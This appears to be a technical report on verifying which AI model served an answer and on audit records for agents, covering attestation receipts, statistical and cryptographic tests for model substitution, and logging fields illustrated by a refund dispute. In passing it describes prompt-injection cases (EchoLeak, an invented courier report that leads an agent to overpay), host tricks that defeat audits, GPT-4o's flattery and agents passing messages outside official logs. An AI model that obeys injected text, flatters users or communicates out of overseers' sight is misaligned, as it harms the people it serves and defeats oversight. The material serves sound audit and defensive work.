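An attestation describes a machine, so it does little to settle a dispute, which is usually about one answer. If a customer complains that the refund agent promised $149 and paid nothing, proof that the server started correctly that morning does little to resolve the complaint.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that the protected program sign a short receipt each time the model answers. The receipt contains digests of the model, the request, the reply and the machine's attestation, along with the time and a sequence number. A customer can add a challenge to the request, which the receipt must repeat. If someone later produces a different version of the reply, its digest won't match the receipt. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that a receipt is missing from that session.

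In the March version of the draft, Tsyrulnikov estimated that signing a receipt for a 1-kilobyte request and a 4-kilobyte reply takes about 37 microseconds on one Amazon server.

The receipt depends on the program to report the model's digest accurately. The July version of the draft warns that this digest does not by itself prove that the server loaded those weights. A verifier must separately establish that the attested program computes the digest from the weights it uses, or that it can load no others. Receipts in this version cover only the main processor's attestation, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode. They also omit sampling settings, which a later version may add, so two receipts could differ only in the reply even if someone had changed how the server picks tokens.

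Digests also protect short texts poorly. Someone who knows that a reply was either "refund approved" or "refund denied" can compute both digests and see which one is in the receipt.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF classes as work in progress, not a standard. The version of 5 July 2026 expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR* (2026) lists the draft's author as a patent holder or applicant, so companies that adopt the format may need a licence.

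### The cost of confidential mode

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on NVIDIA B200 GPUs with and without confidential protection. They used one machine with Intel processors and changed only the protection settings.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering on four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
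| Answering on one GPU, standard software in a slow configuration | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Confidential mode did not noticeably slow the GPU's own calculations. The extra time came from encrypted communication, especially the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each command took about 3.5 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it. In a test program that sent 181 commands to produce each set of tokens, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program sent the same work as one recorded bundle, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Bundling cannot remove the overhead of communication between GPUs, which is why training, which relies heavily on that communication, slows down more.

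An operator can therefore expect a small loss, but only after adapting the software. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, and they did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. Other tests support their explanation. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traced the bottleneck on this generation of GPUs to the encrypted data path. On the older H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead was high for short inputs in small batches and fell as the inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

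### What the proof depends on

Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, but not whether that code is safe. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design does not address, and a model with the correct digest can still give harmful answers. If the approved software contains a bug like the one that made Claude's servers drop the most probable token, every machine running it will still pass attestation.

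Attestation could still provide good evidence that a guardrail is in place. If the measured software includes the output filter and cannot send a reply that bypasses it, an outsider can confirm this without reading anyone's conversations. Gloria Z suggests enforcing safety filters and access controls this way.

The measurement has to cover every setting that could turn the filter off, because feature flags, environment variables and start-up options can change what a program does without changing the program. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits emphasised this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. The flag that disabled Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms would not have changed a measurement that left it out.

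Outsiders also need a way to match a measurement to source code, because auditors read the source but a published digest identifies the compiled program. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source and get an identical file. Gloria Z says that full reproducibility is not yet the norm because builds often pick up small differences from the machine that runs them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest analysing the compiled program when an exact rebuild is impossible. Some developers instead use a trusted build service that signs a record of what it compiled, so outsiders have to trust that service.

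Trusting the signature means trusting the manufacturer, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generate or certify the keys in their chips. Anyone able to misuse that power, including a thief or a government that compelled the company, could sign a statement containing any measurements without having a real chip. An ordinary business may reasonably accept this risk, but two countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty might not, especially if the manufacturer is based in one of them.

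Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken current designs. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. This reply makes sense for a customer who trusts the data centre's physical security and worries mainly about remote intruders or administrators, but it does little to reassure one who distrusts the machine's owner, since the owner can open the machine.

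A valid attestation also covers only the virtual machine that produced it. The same hardware could be running a second virtual machine with a different model and no filters. Binding the connection to the attested machine protects customers from being routed to the second one, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what a whole data centre is doing. Gloria Z gives the example of an operator that hides 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden capacity could in about 116 days reach 10²⁴ operations, the stricter training limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

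## Can a model be identified from its outputs?

A customer whose provider offers no attestation can still test whether it is being served the promised model. Suppose the shop's refund agent uses an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and the shop pays a hosting company to run that model. The host could save money by serving a smaller model or a heavily quantized copy. *NanoZK* (2026) observes that only contracts currently deter providers from such substitutions.

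Hosts also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. By a coarse measure, some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference copy. Such differences would matter a great deal for an agent that issues refunds.

### Comparing answers

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could name only their family and developer. They gave their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also instruct one model to claim to be another, which usually worked in their tests.

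Benchmark scores also do little to expose a quantized copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On the science test GPQA, the copy did slightly better than the original. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the original models' writing from that of their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

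Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole collections of answers with a two-sample test, which estimates whether two samples come from the same distribution. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, because a model that picks tokens at random gives varying answers. The similarity s of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test computes

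D = s(reference, reference) + s(host, host) − 2·s(reference, host)

where each s is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the host's. If the host is running the reference model, a reference answer and a host answer should also agree at about 20 positions, so D is close to 0. If they agree at only 14, D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

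Since D also varies by chance, a program can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and recompute D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the program reports that the models differ. An honest host would therefore fail the test about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on five open models, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers to each. In the median case, the test detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) 77.4% of the time. It always detected a swap between different families of models, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

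An audit in summer 2024 tested 31 commercial endpoints, each an address at which a company serves one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, all of which served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the half-precision version of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's. The test had a false alarm rate of at most 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average among the 31 endpoints. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar.

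A failed test does not show what the host changed. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference model's, but different sampling settings could cause that even if the weights were right. The size of the discrepancy gives some idea of how much it matters. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

A company that rents a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with, but it can save some answers when it approves the model and repeat the prompts each week to look for changes. When a reseller provides the closed model, the official service can be the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official services as the reference to test "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the models offered as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both failed. According to the paper,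 a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditor sampled.

### A test that sends each prompt once

Gao and colleagues' test repeats its prompts, which a host could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary users' messages.

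For each prompt, the customer gets one answer from the host and 100 reference answers from a trusted copy of the model. A program scores each answer by how far down its tokens fall, on a logarithmic scale, when the trusted copy ranks possible tokens from most to least likely. If the host's answer scores higher than 30 of the 100 reference answers, its position is 0.30. An honest host's answer is another sample from the same model, so over many prompts its positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test flags the host if the positions cluster.

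Zhu and colleagues ran this test and the two-sample test on 100 answers each from the host. They measured how often each test detected a substitution, averaged over the full range of substituted requests, from 0% to 100%.

| Change by the host | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy (three models) | 39–64% | 21–63% |
| 8-bit copy (three models) | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model (two models) | 86–90% | 75–82% |

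Both tests detected the hidden prompts, which directly threaten a guardrail, far more reliably than quantization.

The rank test was also unaffected by a harmless difference that set off the two-sample test. On Hugging Face's service, the two-sample test flagged Mistral 7B every time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

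### Hosts that substitute only some answers

A dishonest host can send most requests to the promised model and a few to a cheaper one. Suppose 5% of requests go to the cheaper model, and the shop can recognise every substituted answer. Fifty random checks would all miss the substitution with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The shop needs 59 checks to bring that probability below 5%. If the host substitutes only 1% of answers, the shop needs 299 checks.

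Statistical tests do worse than this because they cannot recognise individual substituted answers. In the two-sample test, the expected value of D is proportional to the square of the substituted share, so substituting 20% of answers produces 1/25 of the discrepancy from full substitution, and 5% produces 1/400. Cai and colleagues found that at 20%, the test flagged a dishonest host hardly more often than an honest one. Even when 8-bit copies completely replaced smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time.

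A customer can detect a partial substitution by collecting more answers. Doubling the number of answers roughly halves the random variation in D, so detecting a 5% substitution takes about 400 times as many answers as detecting a complete one. Gao and colleagues paid at most $0.14 for a Wikipedia audit, so one 400 times as large would cost about $56. But a test that sensitive could also flag an honest host whose software differs slightly from the customer's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also estimates the substituted share, for relays that pass requests on to other companies' models.

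Some providers return the model's probabilities along with the text. Cai and colleagues judge that the strongest software method for identifying a model is to compare these probabilities with those from a trusted copy. In March 2025, however, several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, did not return probabilities.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

Sending the same request to a host and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers, is an unreliable test because even an honest host would often fail it. Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly, even though every server was set to choose the most probable token each time.

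The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order depending on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling.

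These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the server picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model produced 80 different answers to 1,000 copies of the same request. Special software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, so that a verifier can check for exact equality. Hosts with mixed hardware need a check that tolerates some noise.

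The verifier can avoid diverging texts by feeding the host's finished answer to the trusted copy, which computes its own prediction at every position. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

### Comparing activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host keep a small record of the model's activations. After every 32 tokens, the host's software encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer as a polynomial. This takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations. The software keeps the largest values because rounding affects them least.

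The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's approximate size. It also rejects the record if, among the numbers whose exponents match, the fractions differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

| What the host ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
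|---|---|
| The promised model on other processors or with other software | At most 28 |
| The promised model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing some of the same results. They also expect subtler changes, such as a minor edit to a prompt or a little extra training, to be harder to detect. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation was small, so detecting that change might require the verifier to use the same kind of machine as the host.

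A host can defeat TOPLOC by generating the answer with a small model and then running the promised model over it once. The activations that TOPLOC checks then come from the promised model, even though the small model generated the text. This saves the host money because processing a finished answer takes less computation than generating one.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how TOPLOC was used in training a model on computers whose owners the developers did not have to trust. TOPLOC's checks ran up to 100 times faster than the original computation. Verifiers could check a random sample of answers without revealing which ones, so a dishonest contributor risked a penalty on any answer.

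### Checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks whether the promised model would have chosen the host's tokens. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise, and T is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. The noise is generated from a seed, a number that always produces the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and should nearly always get the same token. In tests with an honest host, more than 98% of tokens matched.

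When the tokens differ, the verifier measures the gap between its totals for its own token and the host's. Suppose the verifier's copy gives "approved" a total of 8.31 and "granted" 8.29. If the host returned "granted", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the host returned "denied", with a total of 5.10, the gap is 3.21, which is much harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

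On Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut in which the model's working memory of the conversation is stored in 8 bits. It also detected simulated sampling bugs in which the server picked one token in a hundred at random from the few most likely, but on a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard averaging method missed the mildest version.

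The seed makes the test hard to cheat. Without it, a verifier can only measure how improbable the host's tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a host using a quantized model could adjust the temperature until that average looked right. Detection based on the average then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software, its outputs differed from the reference about as much as they did with the 8-bit shortcut. They left that software out of their main honest baseline and concluded that users must decide which differences to accept.

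A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and can detect a 4-bit quantized copy of a model from only two tokens. It sends 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, but like TOPLOC it cannot show that the model generated the output tokens.

Because so few tokens are enough, a verifier can check individual answers, and the earlier calculation with 59 checks applies. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, 59 checks of an honest host have a 45% chance of raising at least one false alarm, so the verifier should examine more tokens from the same host before accusing it.

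All these methods require the model's weights, so a customer cannot use them on a closed model, but the developer can use them to check its own servers. Token-DiFR also requires the host to reveal or accept a random seed. At temperature zero, sampling is not random, so anyone with a copy of an open model can check a host without its help. A dishonest host could pass this check by serving the promised model only at temperature zero.

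### Proving a computation without revealing the weights

Cryptographic proofs let a customer check a model whose weights remain secret. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, give the example of an investigator who tests a company's model with chosen prompts. The process takes three steps:

1. The company computes a short value from the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. The commitment does not reveal the weights, but the company cannot later use different ones without failing the check.
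2. The company runs the model on the investigator's prompt. It returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. The investigator's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. It needs neither the weights nor a powerful computer.

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties of such a zero-knowledge proof. An honest company can convince the investigator, a dishonest one cannot, and the investigator learns nothing except that the claim is true.

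Language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. zkLLM verifies these multiplications with a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about the value at one randomly chosen point. A company that lied about the sum would almost certainly give a wrong value at that point.

Other operations, such as exponentials, do not reduce to addition and multiplication. For these, zkLLM proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs. To keep the tables small, it splits each input into digits and uses the rule that exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b). An input with a million possible values then needs two tables of 1,000 entries instead of one table of a million.

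For a model with 13 billion parameters, zkLLM produced a proof in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and verifying it took one to three seconds.

*Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. At that rate, the 803 seconds that Karvonen and colleagues give for one proof would cover about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 0.4 seconds per token. The company also has to commit to its weights only once. Ong and colleagues estimated that a 2,000-token answer would need weeks of work with zkLLM, because they counted the full time again for every token.

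Newer systems are faster. Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B took 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, or about 15 to 25 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Part of the improvement comes from a better graphics processor, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. According to the same paper, FlashProve hides them and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second for each parameter the model uses on a token.

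*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Times without a proof were available for only two of the systems, which ran roughly 24 to 1,000 times slower with one. Published times may also be hard to reproduce. The paper tested a public version of zkLLM on a different graphics card and projected 25.5 minutes for a 32-layer model, nearly twice the 13.4 minutes reported for a 13-billion-parameter model.

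Proving on ordinary processors is far slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of about 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 reduced that time by less than 2%, so quantization that makes a model faster to run may not make it much faster to prove.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. The host commits to all the model's intermediate values with a hash tree, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof for Llama 2 7B. The method's security depends on an assumption about how well different models can be distinguished by their internal values.

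Proof systems such as zkLLM work with whole numbers, so the company must first round the model's values. The rounded model may behave slightly differently from the one that testers approved, unless they tested the rounded version. Like an attestation, a proof does not show that the model is safe, and a proof that covers only the model does not show that an output filter ran.

### Hosts that recognise a test

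All three families of methods fail if the host knows which requests are tests and uses the approved model only for those. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and send the matches to the approved model. Zhu and colleagues make this harder by using ordinary messages, but they did not test their method against a host that knew exactly how it worked.

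A customer can also choose which answers to check after receiving them. The host would keep the seed or activation record for every answer, and the customer would pick some at random to be recomputed. Random selection could also reduce the computing needed for proofs. If a proof takes 100 times as much computing as an answer, proving a random 1% of answers would double the total computing, while proving all of them would multiply it by about 100.

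| | Statistical tests | Recomputation | Cryptographic proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they detect | Different models, heavy quantization and hidden jailbreaking prompts; weak on 8-bit copies and occasional substitution | Changed weights, prompts or precision beyond normal noise; with a seed, faulty sampling too | Any departure from the committed computation |
| Access needed | The host's answers and a trusted source of comparison answers | The weights, the full input, and a seed or activation record | The host's cooperation, but not its weights |
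| Cost | Under $1 per audit in 2024; far more answers to detect occasional substitution | One fast pass over each checked answer; about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC's records | About 0.02–0.9 seconds per token to prove; milliseconds to seconds to verify |
| How a host that recognises tests defeats them | Sends test prompts to the genuine model | Uses the genuine model only for expected checks, such as those at temperature zero | Runs and proves the committed model only for test requests |

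## What must a record of an agent's actions contain?

Investigators need an agent's audit trail because proof of which model answered a request does not show what the agent then did with the answer. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow methods from fields such as aviation safety to work out what the trail should include. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as a badly written system prompt, are present whatever the task. Contextual factors, such as a web page containing hidden instructions, come with a particular task. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

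Public reports rarely contain enough detail to tell these causes apart. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Ezell and colleagues could learn from public advisories what had happened, but not whether the model had mistaken the email for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences to find out.

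### A disputed refund, field by field

An investigator can ask eight questions about any action: who asked for it, under whose authority the agent acted, which system was running, what the agent had read, what it decided, what it did, what happened as a result, and what verdict each guardrail returned.

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a $149 lamp arrived broken and attaches a courier's damage report. The refund agent pays $249, and three weeks later the finance department asks why. The table shows a full record of the refund, with invented values.

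| Field | Entry for this refund | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Session, order and times | Session 7F3A, entries 1 to 23, from 10:02 to 10:19 on 3 November | Which events belong to this refund, and did the approval come before the payment? |
| Requester | Account C-2207, logged in with a password and a code | Did the request come from the account that bought the lamp? |
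| Request | The customer's message, word for word | Did the customer ask for more than the price? |
| Authority | Agent account refunds-03, acting for C-2207, with a limit equal to the order total | Could the agent pay this amount without asking anyone? |
| System | Digest of the configuration manifest; model name and version | Which prompt, filters and limits were in force? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, seed 58113 | Can an investigator rerun the decision under the same conditions? |
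| Material read | Order record, returns policy and courier's report, each with its source and digest | Where did the extra $100 come from? |
| Summary | Text written at 10:09 to replace entries 2 to 9 | What was still in the model's input when it decided? |
| Messages between agents | Request to a photo-checking agent at 10:04, and its reply, "frame broken" | Why did the refund agent treat the lamp as damaged? |
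| Decision | Refund $249; stated reason, "price plus compensation owed" | Did the agent choose $249, or did an error in the tool call change the amount? |
| Blocked attempt | $249 refused at 10:11 as above the order total | Did the limit work? |
| Human approval | Duty manager 2, at 10:17, with a copy of the approval screen | Did the manager know where the $100 came from? |
| Change of permission | Limit for this order raised to $249, for one use | Why did the same request succeed the second time? |
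| Action | $249 to the original card, through version 3.1 of the refund tool | What exactly did the agent order? |
| Result | Payment processor's confirmation; total refunded, $0 before and $249 after | Did the money move, and did it move only once? |
| Reply | The message the customer received at 10:19 | What did the shop promise? |
| Guardrail verdicts | Input filter scored the courier's report 0.41 against a threshold of 0.60 and allowed it; permission check refused, then allowed; output filter allowed the reply | Did the input filter misjudge the report, or did it never run? |
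| Recorder | Gateway in front of the payment system | Did the agent write its own record? |

The customer asked only for the price of the lamp, but the courier's report contained a sentence promising $100 in compensation. When the conversation grew long, a program summarised it as "the customer is owed $249" and left out where the figure came from. The permission check correctly blocked the payment, and the agent asked the duty manager, whose screen showed the summary but not the report. The manager approved the payment and raised the limit.

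If the record held only the final payment, the finance department would probably conclude that the permission check had failed, and engineers would look for a bug in code that worked. The full record suggests that the problem lay in the summary and the approval screen. It cannot show whether the courier wrote the sentence or somebody added it, but the shop can send the courier a copy and ask.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the program that drops the source of a claim is a system factor, the sentence in the report is a contextual factor, and treating that sentence as establishing a debt is an error of understanding. The shop could address the first by making summaries keep their sources, the second by treating attachments as unverified, and the third by instructing the agent to pay compensation only when the returns policy provides for it.

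### Entries that are easy to leave out

Many filters record an event only when they block something, so an empty log could mean that there was nothing to block or that somebody switched the filter off. The record should therefore include decisions to allow a message, each with its score and threshold. If a message that should have been blocked scored 0.59 against a threshold of 0.60, that would be a reason to check the threshold, while a score of 0.02 would suggest that the filter fails to detect this kind of text.

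Failed actions often explain later ones. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes the database refuses the request because the agent has sent too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading only the successful actions would think the agent had ignored the order history. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record every action the agent attempted, along with any error codes.

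They also want the record to include a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. The agent's own log may not include this. For example, a browser agent's log may be a series of screenshots, which would not show that the user had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. In the refund record, the totals before and after payment come from the payment system, so they do not depend on the agent's report of success.

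The record of an approval should include a copy of what the approver saw, along with their name and the time. The duty manager approved a $249 refund on the basis of one line of text, and only the copy of the screen shows this. If the manager had instead reduced the refund to $149, the record would also need to keep the agent's original proposal. Otherwise the corrected refund would look like the agent's own work, and the shop would overestimate how well the agent performs without supervision.

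The record should include changes to settings, even those that look harmless. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said, in a passage that Ezell and colleagues quote, that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. An investigator with a record of only the largest change could not have tested that explanation.

When one agent gives work to another, each may keep its own log. The refund agent's entry should contain the message it sent, the reply, and the photo-checking agent's session identifier, so that an investigator can look up which photographs that agent saw. A log of official messages will still omit any that agents send by other means, such as those OpenAI's agents left for one another on a package server.

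A summary should have its own entry, which records its text, the program that wrote it and the entries it replaced. The shop should keep the original entries at least as long as the summary. If it deletes them to save space, nobody can check whether the summary was accurate, even though every later decision depended on it.

### Recording a decision before the action

A log that a program writes after a payment may show that a permission check approved it, but not that the check came first, because someone could have added the approval afterwards. To address this, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that labels each entry as written before, during or after the action. Entries for refusals and for decisions passed to a human must be written before the action. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, every action that moves money, changes outside data or gives work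 to another agent must also have an entry written beforehand. A second entry then records the outcome.

Sharif, of CyberSecAI, published the format as an Internet-Draft in March 2026 and revised it on 19 August, after programmers who had built software from the March version pointed out that a log could meet every requirement without showing that a check had prevented anything. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not formally backed it. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

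The draft works through a £500 payment that takes 1.21 seconds and produces six entries:

1. The session starts, with a list of the agent's tools and a digest of its configuration.
2. The agent calls a service that checks for sanctions.
3. The service replies that there is no match.
4. The gateway records the decision to approve the payment, citing version 3.2 of the payment policy.
5. The gateway records the payment and links it to the approval, whose timestamp is 10 milliseconds earlier.
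6. The session closes.

These six entries are enough to establish that the agent checked for sanctions before paying, and they give the amount in plain text. But an investigator could not tell from them alone who received the payment, because the entries keep the payment call's parameters, which would include the recipient, only as a digest. The investigator also could not tell who requested the payment, because the format has no field for that person.

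The example also shows that the label alone doesn't prove when an entry was written. The gateway marks the sanctions call as recorded beforehand, but the same entry includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could be known only after the call finished. An investigator needs independent evidence of when the recorder wrote each entry.

### Three published lists of fields

Many operators already collect technical records through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives monitoring tools common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists its fields for language models and agents. Engineers use such records mainly to find faults and control costs, so the list includes the number of tokens used and the time before a reply begins. The table compares this list with the other two proposals.

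| Question | Ezell and colleagues | Sharif | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User's prompt, anonymised user and session identifiers | Session identifier only | Conversation identifier and, optionally, the messages |
| Under whose authority? | How the agent gained access to each tool, and whose credentials it used | How far others have verified the agent's identity; optionally, the policy applied | No field listed |
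| Which system? | Exact model and system version, settings, change logs | Agent version; optionally, the model's name; digest of the configuration recommended | Model requested, model that answered, sampling settings, system prompt |
| What had it read? | Complete inputs, including outside material | Optional digest of the input | Messages and retrieved documents |
| What did it decide? | Model's reasoning and planned actions | Type of decision; optionally, a digest of the reasoning | Model's output |
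| What did it do? | Actions taken and attempted | Tool's name and a digest of the parameters | Tool's name and arguments |
| What happened? | Tool's responses, errors, and state before and after | Outcome and a digest of the response | Result of a successful call |
| What did guardrails report? | Outputs of classifiers and other guardrails | Refusals, with optional reasons, and approvals | No field listed |

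Ezell and colleagues ask for the most information, but they describe only the kinds needed and don't specify a format. Sharif's format has twelve required fields, which programs can check, and keeps almost no content. OpenTelemetry can record the content but lacks the fields for authority and approval needed to settle a dispute about money. Its maintainers have moved the AI fields to a separate repository and may have added more since. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, that version is still in development and records content only if the operator enables it.

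A shop could combine them by using OpenTelemetry's names where they exist, Sharif's entries for approvals and refusals, and its own fields for the requester, the filter scores and the state of the payment system. It would have to check the default settings of its recording software, because OpenTelemetry lets such software shorten long messages. If the software cut off the end of the courier's report, the sentence about compensation could be lost. The entry should at least note that the message is incomplete. OpenTelemetry also advises leaving out optional parts of tool definitions by default because they can be large. The shop can still use the manifest digest to verify those parts if it keeps a copy of the definitions the digest refers to.

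### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act probably doesn't require logs for an agent that handles a shop's refunds.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
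|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, or operator | Monitor the system's use, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

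Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, so an investigator might need records from both the employer that rents a CV-ranking agent and the agent's provider. The employer may hold the applications and the rankings, while the provider holds the model's inputs.

For most of these systems, Article 12 specifies what the logs must help people do, but not which fields they must contain. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the logs must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These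 logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

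Sharif's draft is not a reliable guide to operators' legal duties. The August version still gives the old date, wrongly applies the biometric minimum to every high-risk system, and misattributes the six-month period to Article 12. Its recommendation to keep high-risk logs for twelve months is still sensible, because if logs are kept for only six months, half the year's records could be gone by the time of an annual audit.

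Standards are supposed to give detailed guidance on what to log. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements for logging in AI systems and an information model that developers can adapt. Sharif wrongly describes it as a standard for the life cycle of AI systems, which is ISO/IEC 5338. According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of 24970 calls for logging during routine operation, during automated checks and when a person intervenes. Entries would cover errors and their severity, retries, fallbacks and escalations, with times and component identifiers. The draft does not impose a fixed format, so two compliant logs could still be hard to compare.

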